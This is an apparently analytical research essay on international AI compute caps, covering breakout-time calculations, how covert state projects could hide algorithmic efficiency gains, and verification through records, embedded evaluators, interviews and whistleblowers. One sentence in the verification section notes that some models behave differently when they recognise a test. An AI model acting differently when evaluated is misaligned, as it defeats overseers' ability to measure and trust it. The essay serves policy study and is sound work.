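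According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the planners expect inspectors to trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. They calculate that a government using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to get a decisive military advantage. In the illustrative case here, 500,000 chips finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 58 days. The planners' estimate is much longer because they expect a covert project to need years of research and many experiments before its researchers know what to train. If the necessary methods became public, the project could skip much of that work.

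Full publication could slow research because companies would profit less from finding methods they can't keep to themselves. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a company would still benefit from using a new method first, and that many researchers prefer to work where they can publish. One reader had interviewed a member of the Plan A team on a podcast and reported that the member found the second point compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

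Another reader doubted that regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset that seems to make its model slightly more capable. By the time an overstretched American agency has looked into it, European and American companies have copied the idea. The regulators let it pass because nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over one small improvement. Much algorithmic progress does consist of small improvements like this. If regulation slowed progress by a factor of two, required compute would again fall 2.4-fold each year.

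Publication also affects how much a covert project learns. The planners guess, very roughly, that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak if research were fully public, just under half if researchers worked behind a security barrier and auditors released edited reports, and about 14 percent if researchers stayed inside secure data centres and couldn't communicate with the outside. If algorithms improve at the slowed rate of 2.4-fold a year, a two-thirds leak gives a covert project about 1.8-fold a year. A 14 percent leak gives it only 1.3-fold, even at the full sixfold rate.

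On these figures, strict secrecy would protect a chip cap better than halving the speed of research. The planners reject secrecy mainly because outside experts couldn't check whether companies and regulators were making safe decisions, and because they think it would be extremely hard to achieve. Secrecy would also protect the cap less if the two governments supervised each other's secret research, because both would know about any very efficient algorithm and either could use it in a covert project.

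### Davidson's objection

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that under Plan A, the longer the deal lasts, the more dangerous its collapse would be. In the scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while companies publish new algorithms that regulators then forbid them to use. If the deal collapses, a country can combine those chips with the forbidden methods almost immediately.

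Davidson is mainly worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start one.

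The same growth shortens an ordinary training run. A government with 10,000 declared chips at signature would have a million by 2033 if its stock grew in line with the total. If it then expelled the inspectors, it could finish the 95-month run in 29 days, even with no improvement in algorithms. To deter this, Plan A would put each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. Davidson doubts that a government would destroy the other's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own in return.

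Davidson therefore leans towards stopping the growth in hardware first and raising capability slowly through software. Davidson acknowledges two drawbacks. Adding compute is probably a safer way to improve AI, because developers can use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can read. Software advances are also likely to leak to covert projects. Better security would reduce the leaks, and developers could favour algorithms that work well only in large training runs, or design their software to run badly on the chips a covert project is likely to have.

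Davidson isn't sure which policy is safer, but thinks governments can change course more easily if they begin by limiting hardware, because they can build more data centres later if software progress proves too dangerous. If they build the data centres first and then find they can't control them, they would have to destroy very valuable property.

Whether to limit hardware or algorithms depends partly on which violator worries negotiators more. A government that might seize its own declared chips is a reason to limit hardware, while a covert project that can't get more chips is a reason to limit algorithms. MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips, but it would stop much of the AI development that the other two policies try to preserve.

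One commenter who had worked on Plan A prefers to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let the shortage slow algorithmic progress. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That estimate relies on experiments needing as much compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If Barnett is right, the shortage would slow algorithmic progress much less.

### Adding both effects to the calculation

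An agreement can change the breakout calculation in two ways. It may slow the discovery of new algorithms, which lengthens the halving time h. It may also give a violator access to methods that somebody already knows but that the violator isn't yet using. Let J be the factor by which those methods reduce required compute. A training run that starts t months after signature then takes

T(t) = (T0 / J) × 2^(−t/h),

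and the cap stops giving enough warning after

t* = h × log2(T0 / (J × W)) months.

If J is 2, the crossing date comes one halving time earlier. The table shows the dates for the 95-month case with a warning time of 12 months. In the last column, progress starts at sixfold a year and fades because research compute is frozen, with β equal to 1.

| One-off gain J | Sixfold a year | 2.4-fold a year | Frozen research compute |
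|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | month 14 | month 28 | month 46 |
| 2 | month 9 | month 18 | month 20 |
| 2.4 | month 8 | month 16 | month 15 |
| 4 | month 5 | month 9 | month 7 |
| 7.2 | within a month | month 1 | within a month |

A moderate one-off gain can cancel the benefit of slower research. Here, a J of 2.8 cancels all the time gained by halving the logarithmic rate. Freezing research compute helps most when J is small, because progress stays fast in the first year and slows only later. If J is 7.9 or more, the cap fails on the day it takes effect.

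Nobody has measured J, but the lead of American companies gives a rough idea of its size. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. At the sixfold rate, six months of progress reduces required compute 2.4-fold. If the whole lead came from better algorithms, and the agreement made companies publish them, J for a Chinese covert project would be about 2.4. If research also slowed to half its logarithmic rate, the cap would last 16 months, only two months longer than with no publication and no slowdown.

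The true figure could be lower, because part of the American lead comes from having more chips and some of the methods may already have leaked. It could be higher if companies have important methods they haven't yet used in a released model. A gain of 7.2, the estimated effect of the Transformer, would be an extreme case.

To avoid counting the same gain twice, J should cover only methods that somebody knew when the agreement was signed, and the halving time should cover later discoveries, including any that regulators forbid companies to use. Suppose research keeps reducing the compute needed by 2.4-fold a year for two years, but no company may apply the results. The models on sale show no improvement from algorithms, yet a violator that reads the published papers needs only a sixth of the compute. A negotiator should therefore base the halving time on what researchers are discovering, even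 if the permitted models have stopped improving.

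## Checking whether a party can hide its efficiency gains

To calculate a crossing date, a negotiator has to assume how efficient the violator's algorithms are, which the violator has good reason to keep secret. The violator may try to hide a better method, the experiments that led to it, or the full training run that uses it, and inspectors have a different chance of detecting each.

### Methods, experiments and training runs

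A method is the hardest to find because it is only information. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND on how to protect such information, points out that a valuable method may fit into a few lines of pseudocode, which one person can memorise. Researchers may therefore know a new method even if an inspector searches their laboratory and finds none. Sometimes the finished model reveals a method, as when the first reasoning models visibly worked through problems at length. But a subtle change in training may leave no sign that outsiders can recognise.

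A party can hide the small experiments that produce a promising idea more easily than the larger ones that confirm it. About half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 catalogue needed the equivalent of eight H100s or fewer, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no way to find every cluster of that size reliably. But people who train large models report that many ideas work in small tests and then do badly at scale, so a project that wants to be sure of a method has to test it on more chips, which is easier to notice.

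A full training run needs the most chips for the longest time, so it leaves the most evidence, but that evidence shrinks as required compute falls. The table shows how many H100s a violator needs to finish the illustrative 10^27 FLOP run in one year, at 40 percent utilisation, if required compute falls sixfold each year. The last column applies Scher and colleagues' rough judgements about which sites intelligence services could find.

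| Start of the run | H100s needed | Could intelligence services find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| At signature | 79,000 | Probably |
| After 12 months | 13,000 | Probably |
| After 24 months | 2,200 | Uncertain |
| After 36 months | 370 | Doubtful |
| After 48 months | 61 | Quite difficult |

Concealing a more efficient method also makes a secret training run harder to find. If the violator's methods are six times as efficient as the inspectors believe, the inspectors will look for a site with 13,000 chips when the real one has 2,200.

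### How wrong outside estimates can be

AI companies already hide their efficiency from competitors, which gives some idea of how much a government could hide. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

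backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of the people who replied, Vladimir Nesov, had previously guessed that models in Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov now thinks that several Opus models probably used less than 10^26, though Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

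According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said laboratories usually keep their training compute figures secret for competitive reasons. He accepted that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic, but thought the issue now mattered more than the secrecy. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but can't check because it doesn't know their figures.

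Errors of this kind make a chip cap look safer than it is. Suppose negotiators estimate C0 by scaling up from a model that they think took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, when it really took 10^26. Their C0 is then three times too high, and so is T0. In general, if they overestimate required compute by a factor e, they put the crossing date too late by

h × log2(e) months.

If a party hides a threefold efficiency gain (e = 3) and required compute falls sixfold a year, the cap stops giving a year's warning a little over seven months sooner. A run that appears to take 95 months at signature would actually take 32, and the cap would stop giving a year's warning after six and a half months instead of 14.

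The error can also distort the measured rate of progress. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute threefold, the error cancels out when they compare models. But if they know the compute of an older, open model and overestimate that of a newer, closed one, they will underestimate progress. Suppose the older model took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the newer one matched it a year later with 10^24. Outsiders who believe the newer model took 3 × 10^24 will calculate that the compute needed fell sixfold, when it actually fell 18-fold. If they overestimate only the older model's compute, they will think progress is faster than it is.

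A negotiator who made the threefold errors in both C0 and the rate would expect the cap to last 14 months when it would last four. Kaplan's statement doesn't show how large the errors are for each model, so outsiders can't simply correct for them.

### What METR learned and couldn't publish

Access to a company helps evaluators, but much of what they learn may stay secret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and the use of AI.

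METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. These figures measure capability on well-specified tasks, so they don't directly show how long it takes for the required compute to halve.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

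An international inspectorate would face the same problem with higher stakes. A government might believe its own inspectors' report that a rival has made no large gains, but its allies would have to take the conclusion on trust. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers, too, were unsure how to put it together. Even a fully cooperative party may therefore be unable to state its rate of progress precisely.

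### What it takes to protect a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research and security, who worried most about leaks through people, including accidental leaks in casual conversations or conference talks. Anthropic or OpenAI can keep a trained model on guarded servers, but the companies' methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of researchers, executives and many other staff. Engineers who apply a method usually have to know at least part of it. Important methods aren't necessarily easier to guard. The idea behind the transformer, for example, was simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

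The study describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable adversary than the last. At the first two levels, a company follows good ordinary security practice and shares sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third level is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. It requires the company to divide its research into formal compartments, each with its own access list, and to monitor what passes between them. The fourth level is meant to stop most operations by leading intelligence agencies. At this level, the company encrypts each compartment separately and restricts its researchers' travel and remote work.

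The fifth level is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Researchers would work only in isolated, physically hardened buildings and might have to live on site. Such facilities can take years to build and staff. The experts mostly agreed that the higher levels would be costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

One of the study's examples is a fictional company with the kind of secret that matters for a chip cap, a training recipe that reaches a given capability with much less compute than its competitors need. A researcher on the data team wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. At the second level, the head of the recipe team gives the researcher only a summary. At the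 third, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material.

These measures would also slow the fall in breakout time by keeping the recipe from covert projects elsewhere, but they would keep it from inspectors too. At the fifth level, only people cleared by a single country may see the most sensitive methods, and the company doesn't routinely share them with foreign governments. Under an agreement between the United States and China, half the inspectors might work for a foreign government. If those inspectors read the recipe, they could pass it to the rival most likely to run a covert project.

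Compartments also leave fewer people who understand a whole project and could therefore recognise and report a violation. A government could justify all these restrictions as protection against theft, so an inspector couldn't treat secrecy as evidence of cheating.

Part of the conflict disappears if inspectors learn how large a gain is without learning how it works. The summary at the third level is a small example, since it shows the researcher how the recipe's efficiency varies but not which techniques it uses. Scher suggests that software could review a company's code and report only findings that bear on compliance. Other governments would then need proof that the software had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Even knowing the size of the gain would help a rival somewhat, by showing that such a gain is possible and worth looking for.

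### Checks on declared companies

Records of computation would show how much compute a company uses for experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job, including who started it, which chips it used, how long it ran, and what code and data it used. The company would sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable and publish the totals for each group, for example every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. A verifier could use the totals to estimate E, the experimental compute that helps determine how fast algorithms improve.

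Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Whether that is good enough depends on what the violator wants to hide. Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, and 6 percent of their work escapes the records. That is about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, which is far too little for a training run of 10^27 FLOP but enough for 76,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took no more compute than one such experiment. If the compute required for the full training run falls sixfold a year, then after about 17 months it would be down to the amount the company could hide in a year.

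Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test such records. A verifier repeats a sample of the recorded jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and checks that the results match. The company then has to show that any unexplained chip time is too little for a violation. This method works best against large training runs, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a mutually trusted data centre would be hard to arrange. Better algorithms also make it harder for the company to rule out a violation, because a violation then takes less chip time.

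Embedded evaluators can compare the records with what they see and hear at work. Scher points to American nuclear power plants, where the regulator has stationed full-time resident inspectors since 1978. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as the company's internal risk teams, and to have them monitor figures such as its compute allocation.

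METR's earlier work shows what evaluators can catch. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also found the report's evidence inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, again agrees that the risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

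These were mistakes and disagreements at a company that had invited the evaluators in. A government hiding a project from a rival would keep evaluators away from it. Evaluators could still stop a covert project from using declared chips. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for previously unknown methods. A government might find a method on a few hidden chips and then want to apply it on a large monitored cluster. The review could catch that, but it wouldn't help if the government also had enough hidden chips for the full run.

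A verifier can estimate a party's efficiency without seeing its methods if the party discloses how much compute each model took and lets others test the model. The verifier needs both the compute figures and the test results. OpenAI's loss series, for example, gives results without compute figures. The verifier also needs proof that the tested model is the one the party described, and Scher and Thiergart think today's chips may not be secure enough to provide that proof against a determined state.

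Tests could also reveal a capability gain that the declared compute and known methods don't explain. Scher would treat such a gain as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a violation, because researchers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from its training compute and methods. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. And a party could leave its best method out of every model it discloses, so the disclosed models give only a lower limit on its efficiency.

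### Interviews, whistleblowers and AI researchers

Checking on AI researchers can reveal projects that don't appear in any company's records. Barnett argues that so few people can currently advance the frontier of AI that other governments might notice if a secret project recruited some of the best.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let officials interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields, and monitor where they work. The researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The agreement's model for monitoring employment is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so they wouldn't help other countries build weapons.

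An interview could reveal a method that its inventor never wrote down, which no audit of chips can do. But it could easily miss such a method, since the interviewer depends on honest answers. American intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, but scientists haven't established that these screen people reliably. Barnett adds that researchers may move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a government may deny inspectors access to its classified research even if it isn't breaking the agreement. A missing researcher or a refused interview is a reason to investigate further.

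Whistleblowers are more useful when inspectors don't know which project to ask about. Scher thinks that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are together probably the most effective way to detect covert projects. An agreement could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But someone who works on one piece of a compartmented project may not know enough about its purpose to realize that something is wrong, and a small, loyal team may contain nobody willing to talk.

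All of these checks work only if research requires people, but AI systems may soon do most of it. A government could then copy AI researchers instead of recruiting human ones. The copies wouldn't leave another employer, attend interviews or ask for asylum. Scher concludes that once AI systems are good enough at research, a covert project will need only compute. Barnett agrees that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective.

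AI systems are already contributing to this research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it is very unsure. AI systems are easier to monitor than human researchers in one respect, because watching everything they write raises fewer legal and moral objections. Inspectors could scan the work of AI systems on declared chips for forbidden research. But such systems can run on relatively few chips, so scanning would give high confidence only if nearly every cluster were under inspection. An agreement that takes effect before AI systems can do this research unaided could rely much more on interviews and whistleblowers than a later one could.

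### Prices, spending and model performance

Outsiders can also estimate a party's efficiency without its cooperation, using the price it charges for its models. They work backwards from the price and a likely profit margin to the cost of running the model, then to its size, then to the compute needed to train a model of that size. Every step requires an assumption, and several sets of assumptions can fit the same price.

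Nesov's revision after Kaplan's statement shows how loose the method is. To fit the lower training compute, Nesov cut the estimated number of active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text) in the Opus 4 models from 650 billion to about 450 billion. Nesov also assumed that Anthropic's chips do less useful work when serving customers, that it trained the models with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and that it used less data per parameter. The new assumptions fit the prices about as well as the old ones. The hardware estimate fell only by half, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because 16-bit operations take an H100 about twice as long. The error that matters for breakout time was therefore smaller than the error in FLOP suggests.

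A company's total spending gives even less information about a single training run. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation costs about $140 million, so that budget would have paid for about 70 such runs. Outsiders can't tell from the total how much went to serving customers, experiments or one large run.

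Model performance and prices are most useful as a warning. If a party sells a much better model at the same price and hasn't added chips, it has probably become more efficient in some way. But under an agreement that forbids better models, a violator wouldn't reveal its gains in the products it sells.

### What a verifier should assume

A verifier can't show that a party has no undeclared methods, so it should assume that some exist and estimate how large the gain could be. A reasonable starting point is the time since it last had reliable evidence about the party's efficiency. If that was d months ago, required compute for that party could since have fallen by a factor of

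2^(d/h).

When d is 12, this is a factor of 6 at the full rate of progress and about 2.4 at half the logarithmic rate. Embedded evaluators and disclosed training figures keep d small for a declared company, but they do little to reduce it for a covert project, for which d may go back to the day of signature.

The full rate is a cautious assumption for most covert projects. A small hidden group is unlikely to discover as much as the whole field did when everyone worked openly, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that even a stolen method helps only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Scher guesses, very tentatively, that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The case for a lower rate is much weaker if the violator has AI systems that can do the research and enough hidden chips to run them.

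The verifier should also correct the starting figure, C0, when it comes from outside estimates of closed models. Dividing it by three is a sensible precaution until the developers provide verifiable figures. The factor of three comes from one outsider's estimate for one company, and it is on the cautious side because Nesov's hardware estimate fell only by half.

In the 95-month case, suppose that C0 came from such estimates and that a covert project has spent a year making undeclared efficiency gains at half the usual logarithmic rate. The verifier should then plan for a training run of about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27, which takes 13 months with 10,000 chips.

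## Setting the cap with a margin for error and lowering it over time

If the other parties need a year's warning, a 13-month training run leaves one month to spare, and the estimate behind the 13-month figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Negotiators therefore need to know how likely the cap is to fail at each date, as well as when it fails under the central estimate. They also need a plan for lowering the cap as algorithms improve.

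### How the errors combine

A mistake about required compute or the rate of progress multiplies breakout time by some factor, so it is easier to work with logarithms. On a log10 scale, a factor of ten is one unit. If required compute falls by g units a year (0.78 for a sixfold fall), then after t years

log10 T(t) = log10 T0 − g × t.

Let σ0 be the standard error in log10 T0 and σg the standard error in g. The true value lies within one standard error of the estimate about two times in three. If the two errors are independent, the standard error in log10 T(t) is

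√(σ0² + t² × σg²).

The second term grows with t because an error in the yearly rate builds up. If the rate is too low by 0.3 units, the estimate is off by 0.3 units after one year and 0.6 after two.

In the 95-month case with sixfold progress, suppose that σ0 is 0.5 and σg is 0.3. These values are illustrative. They mean that the run at signature probably takes between 30 and 300 months, and that required compute probably falls between threefold and twelvefold a year. Leaving out the fixed time F, the results are as follows:

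| Start of the run | Central estimate | 80 percent range | Chance of under 12 months | Chance of under 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signature | 95 months | 22 to 416 months | 4% | 1% |
| After 1 year | 16 months | 2.8 to 89 months | 42% | 23% |
| After 2 years | 2.6 months | 8 days to 26 months | 80% | 68% |

On the central estimate, the cap gives a year's warning until month 14. But there is a 42 percent chance that it stops doing so within the first year. Negotiators who will accept only a 10 percent chance of this have to lower the cap after about four months.

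For the first 20 months, uncertainty about T0 matters more than uncertainty about the rate, so a better estimate of the compute the forbidden system needs is more useful than a better measurement of progress. That estimate is also harder to get, because nobody has built the system. If the system needs a tenth of the compute the parties expected, the crossing date comes about 3.3 halving times earlier. That is about 27 months if required compute halves every eight months, and 15 months if it falls sixfold a year.

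The value of 0.3 for σg is probably too small. Anson Ho's 80 percent range for progress including later training, 2-fold to 50-fold a year, implies a σg of about 0.55. With that value, the chance of a breakout in under six months rises from 23 to 29 percent after one year, but falls from 68 to 62 percent after two. It falls because the central estimate is below six months by then, so greater uncertainty makes it more likely that progress was slow enough to keep breakout time above six months.

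The two errors may not be independent either, because overestimating the compute behind new closed models can make C0 too high and the rate too low. If the errors always went together in this way, the combined error would be σ0 + t × σg, and after one year the chance that breakout would take less than six months would be 30 percent.

### How fast the cap would have to fall

To keep the length of a training run constant while required compute falls, the number of chips has to fall at the same rate:

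N(t) = N0 × 2^(−t/h).

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the parties divide the cap by six every year. The table shows three such schedules, all for a forbidden system that needs 10^27 FLOP when the parties sign. The last one includes a margin for the errors above.

| Months after signature | Chips that keep the run at 95 months | Chips that keep the run at 12 months | Chips that give a 90 percent chance of at least 12 months |
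|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 79,000 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 1,700 | 13,000 | 2,400 |
| 24 | 280 | 2,200 | 220 |
| 36 | 46 | 370 | 18 |
| 48 | 8 | 61 | 1 |

The margin divides the cap by 4.4 when the agreement is signed but by 46 after four years, because the parties have to predict progress four years ahead. Measuring progress regularly makes the margin much smaller. For example, if a review at month 24 finds that progress has been exactly sixfold a year, only C0 and the coming year's rate remain uncertain, and the cap for month 36 can be 66 chips instead of 18.

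The cap also has to be low enough on the last day before each review. If the parties meet once a year and want to keep the run at 95 months, they have to start with 1,700 chips instead of 10,000. With quarterly reviews they can start with 6,400, but then have to give up 36 percent of the remaining chips every three months.

Governments may find it hard to agree on such large and frequent cuts. Under MIRI's unanimity rule, one country could block a cut that the others thought urgent. An agreement could avoid this by making the cuts automatic and requiring a unanimous vote to cancel one.

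### Where the schedule becomes unenforceable

A lower legal limit doesn't remove hidden chips. The 10,000 chips in the example include some hidden ones, so the schedule works only if inspectors and intelligence services can find smaller and smaller clusters.

With sixfold annual progress, keeping the run at 95 months means lowering the cap to 1,000 chips after 15 months and 100 chips after 31. Based on Scher and colleagues' judgements about which sites intelligence services could find, this schedule probably becomes unenforceable between those dates. If required compute instead halves every eight months, the cap reaches those levels after 27 and 53 months.

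At the sixfold rate, the cap falls to 16 chips, the largest cluster MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, after 43 months, and to a single H100 after just over five years. Barnett thinks control through hardware would probably be infeasible by the time one consumer chip was enough. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its limits thinks superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter wants a plan that doesn't depend on one.

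Other measures could give governments some more time. For small clusters that train together over the internet, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Neither would help much against a single cluster powerful enough by itself. Faster detection and response would help against both kinds of cluster. Reducing the warning time needed from 12 months to 6 delays the crossing date by one halving time, as much as halving the number of chips would, without anyone having to find more chips.

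Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because researchers can't unlearn a method, but considers the spread of chips only difficult to reverse. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A falling cap can keep up with moderate progress for a while, especially if the agreement also slows research. If algorithms improve 2.4-fold a year, for example, the scheduled cap doesn't fall to 1,000 chips until month 32 or to 100 until month 63.

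### Why MIRI chose its limits on training

FLOP limits on individual training runs become less effective in the same way. A limit set at a thousandth of the compute the forbidden system now needs would allow developers to train it after 46 months if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year.

In a post about how it chose its limits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it would ideally limit what AI systems can do. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. Inspectors can enforce a compute limit before anyone builds a dangerous system.

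It is hard to choose the level of the cap. Scaling laws can predict a model's loss from its training compute, but they don't show what a model with that loss can do. They also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI thinks more reliable predictions might be possible once an agreement had stopped progress in both, but not while they are improving quickly.

MIRI therefore describes its limits as gambles. The 10^24 FLOP limit is a bet that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute using the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement. Inspectors would check for newer methods only in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so the lower limit is a bet that nobody could train one with less compute than that, even with methods discovered illegally after the agreement.

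If the first bet is right, illegal research has to make training at least 100 times as efficient before the second one fails. That would take 31 months at sixfold a year, and almost ten years at 1.6-fold a year, the faster of the two rates in the AI Futures Project's thought experiment about a hidden project. The second bet is therefore much safer if the research restrictions are effective.

The numbers also take into account the delay before an agreement takes force, which MIRI expects to be one to two years after the proposal. Algorithms would improve in the meantime, and at the sixfold rate this would shrink any safety margin by a factor of 6 to 36. The numbers also reflect MIRI's view that current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

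There are also reasons to set the limit higher. A limit that is too low would deprive people of useful AI, and hobbyists could break it by accident. Larger training runs are also easier to notice. MIRI gave this last point little weight, though it admits that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably. It adds that a two-year run on such a cluster would be longer than any before it, so somebody might detect it.

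MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is well below the thresholds in existing law. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars and uses about a quarter of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. One reader pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP, and that a California law, SB 53, defines frontier models as those above 10^26. Governments might therefore reject MIRI's limit as extreme. The reader thought legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility, and MIRI agreed that its own analysis was more about safety.

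MIRI isn't committed to these exact numbers, and its draft allows the parties to change them. The formula for the chip cap also gives the size of each cut to the FLOP limit, with that limit replacing the number of chips. Lowering only the cap or only the limit would leave a gap, because a covert project could ignore a low FLOP limit, and a company could legally train a dangerous model on monitored chips under a low chip cap.

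### A target measured in breakout time

An agreement could fix the breakout time instead of the number of chips or FLOP. The September 2026 proposal does this, with a target of two to three years. The parties would adjust which models people may keep and how many chips each holder may have, so that a capable violator would always need at least that long to reach a dangerous capability.

The proposal uses a length of time because AI systems now help to build their successors. Each step towards the dangerous level makes the next one faster, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way takes less time than going from 60 to 80. A model that is harmless in itself can therefore be too advanced to permit, because a violator could use it to reach the dangerous level before anyone noticed.

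The target would also tighten when a new method leaks. In the proposal's example, the agreement permits Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7, and somebody then leaks a method that makes algorithms 20 percent more efficient. The authority in charge should strongly consider ordering the destruction of Model 8 and allowing nothing more powerful than Model 7. If somebody instead releases a powerful model that anyone can download, the authority should reduce the number of chips each holder may have.

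The example is deliberately simple, but it shows how often such an authority might have to act. At the sixfold rate, algorithms improve by 20 percent in about five weeks. A government wouldn't destroy its best model that often, so an agreement would need to save that response for large jumps. It could offset small gains by reducing the number of chips. Dividing that number by 1.2 would cancel a 20 percent gain.

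Destroying models also has a limited effect because it can't move a violator's starting point below the best model that people have already downloaded. The proposal puts these open models only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. It estimates that, in September 2026, developers were only one to two years from AI that could improve itself without human help. On that estimate, a target of two to three years would require governments to give up some existing models, and the proposal suggests starting with GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

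With σ0 at 0.5, the error calculation gives a 17 percent chance that a calculated breakout time of three years is really less than one year, and a 27 percent chance for a calculated time of two years. To reduce the chance to 5 percent, the parties would have to aim for 80 months, or more than six and a half years. A target of two to three years is therefore reasonable if the parties can measure required compute more accurately than assumed here, but otherwise it leaves a substantial chance that the real breakout time is less than one year.

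### When monitoring becomes too expensive

As breakout time shrinks, the parties can try to compensate by monitoring more intensively, but the burden of monitoring may eventually outweigh the agreement's value to them. Gan's model of two paused countries shows how this happens.

The country behind can secretly advance through its own research or by learning from the leader. At first, learning from the leader supplies 81 percent of its progress. It learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so a six-month lag takes 12 months to make up. Computing capacity doubles every six months in both countries. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore closes the same gap faster.

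| Start of the secret project | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the beginning of the pause | 12.00 months |
| After 6 months | 10.25 months |
| After 12 months | 8.61 months |
| After 18 months | 7.10 months |
| After 24 months | 5.74 months |

If the other country can restart its own programme immediately, the catch-up time is also its response window, the time it has to discover the project and react. Gan then compares what a country gains by complying with what it gains by cheating. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Monitoring discovers a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month. Over a window of w months, the project escapes discovery with probability e^(−m × w). A country that is caught ends up in an open race. It therefore has no reason to cheat if

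2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)),

which means that m has to be at least 0.383 / w.

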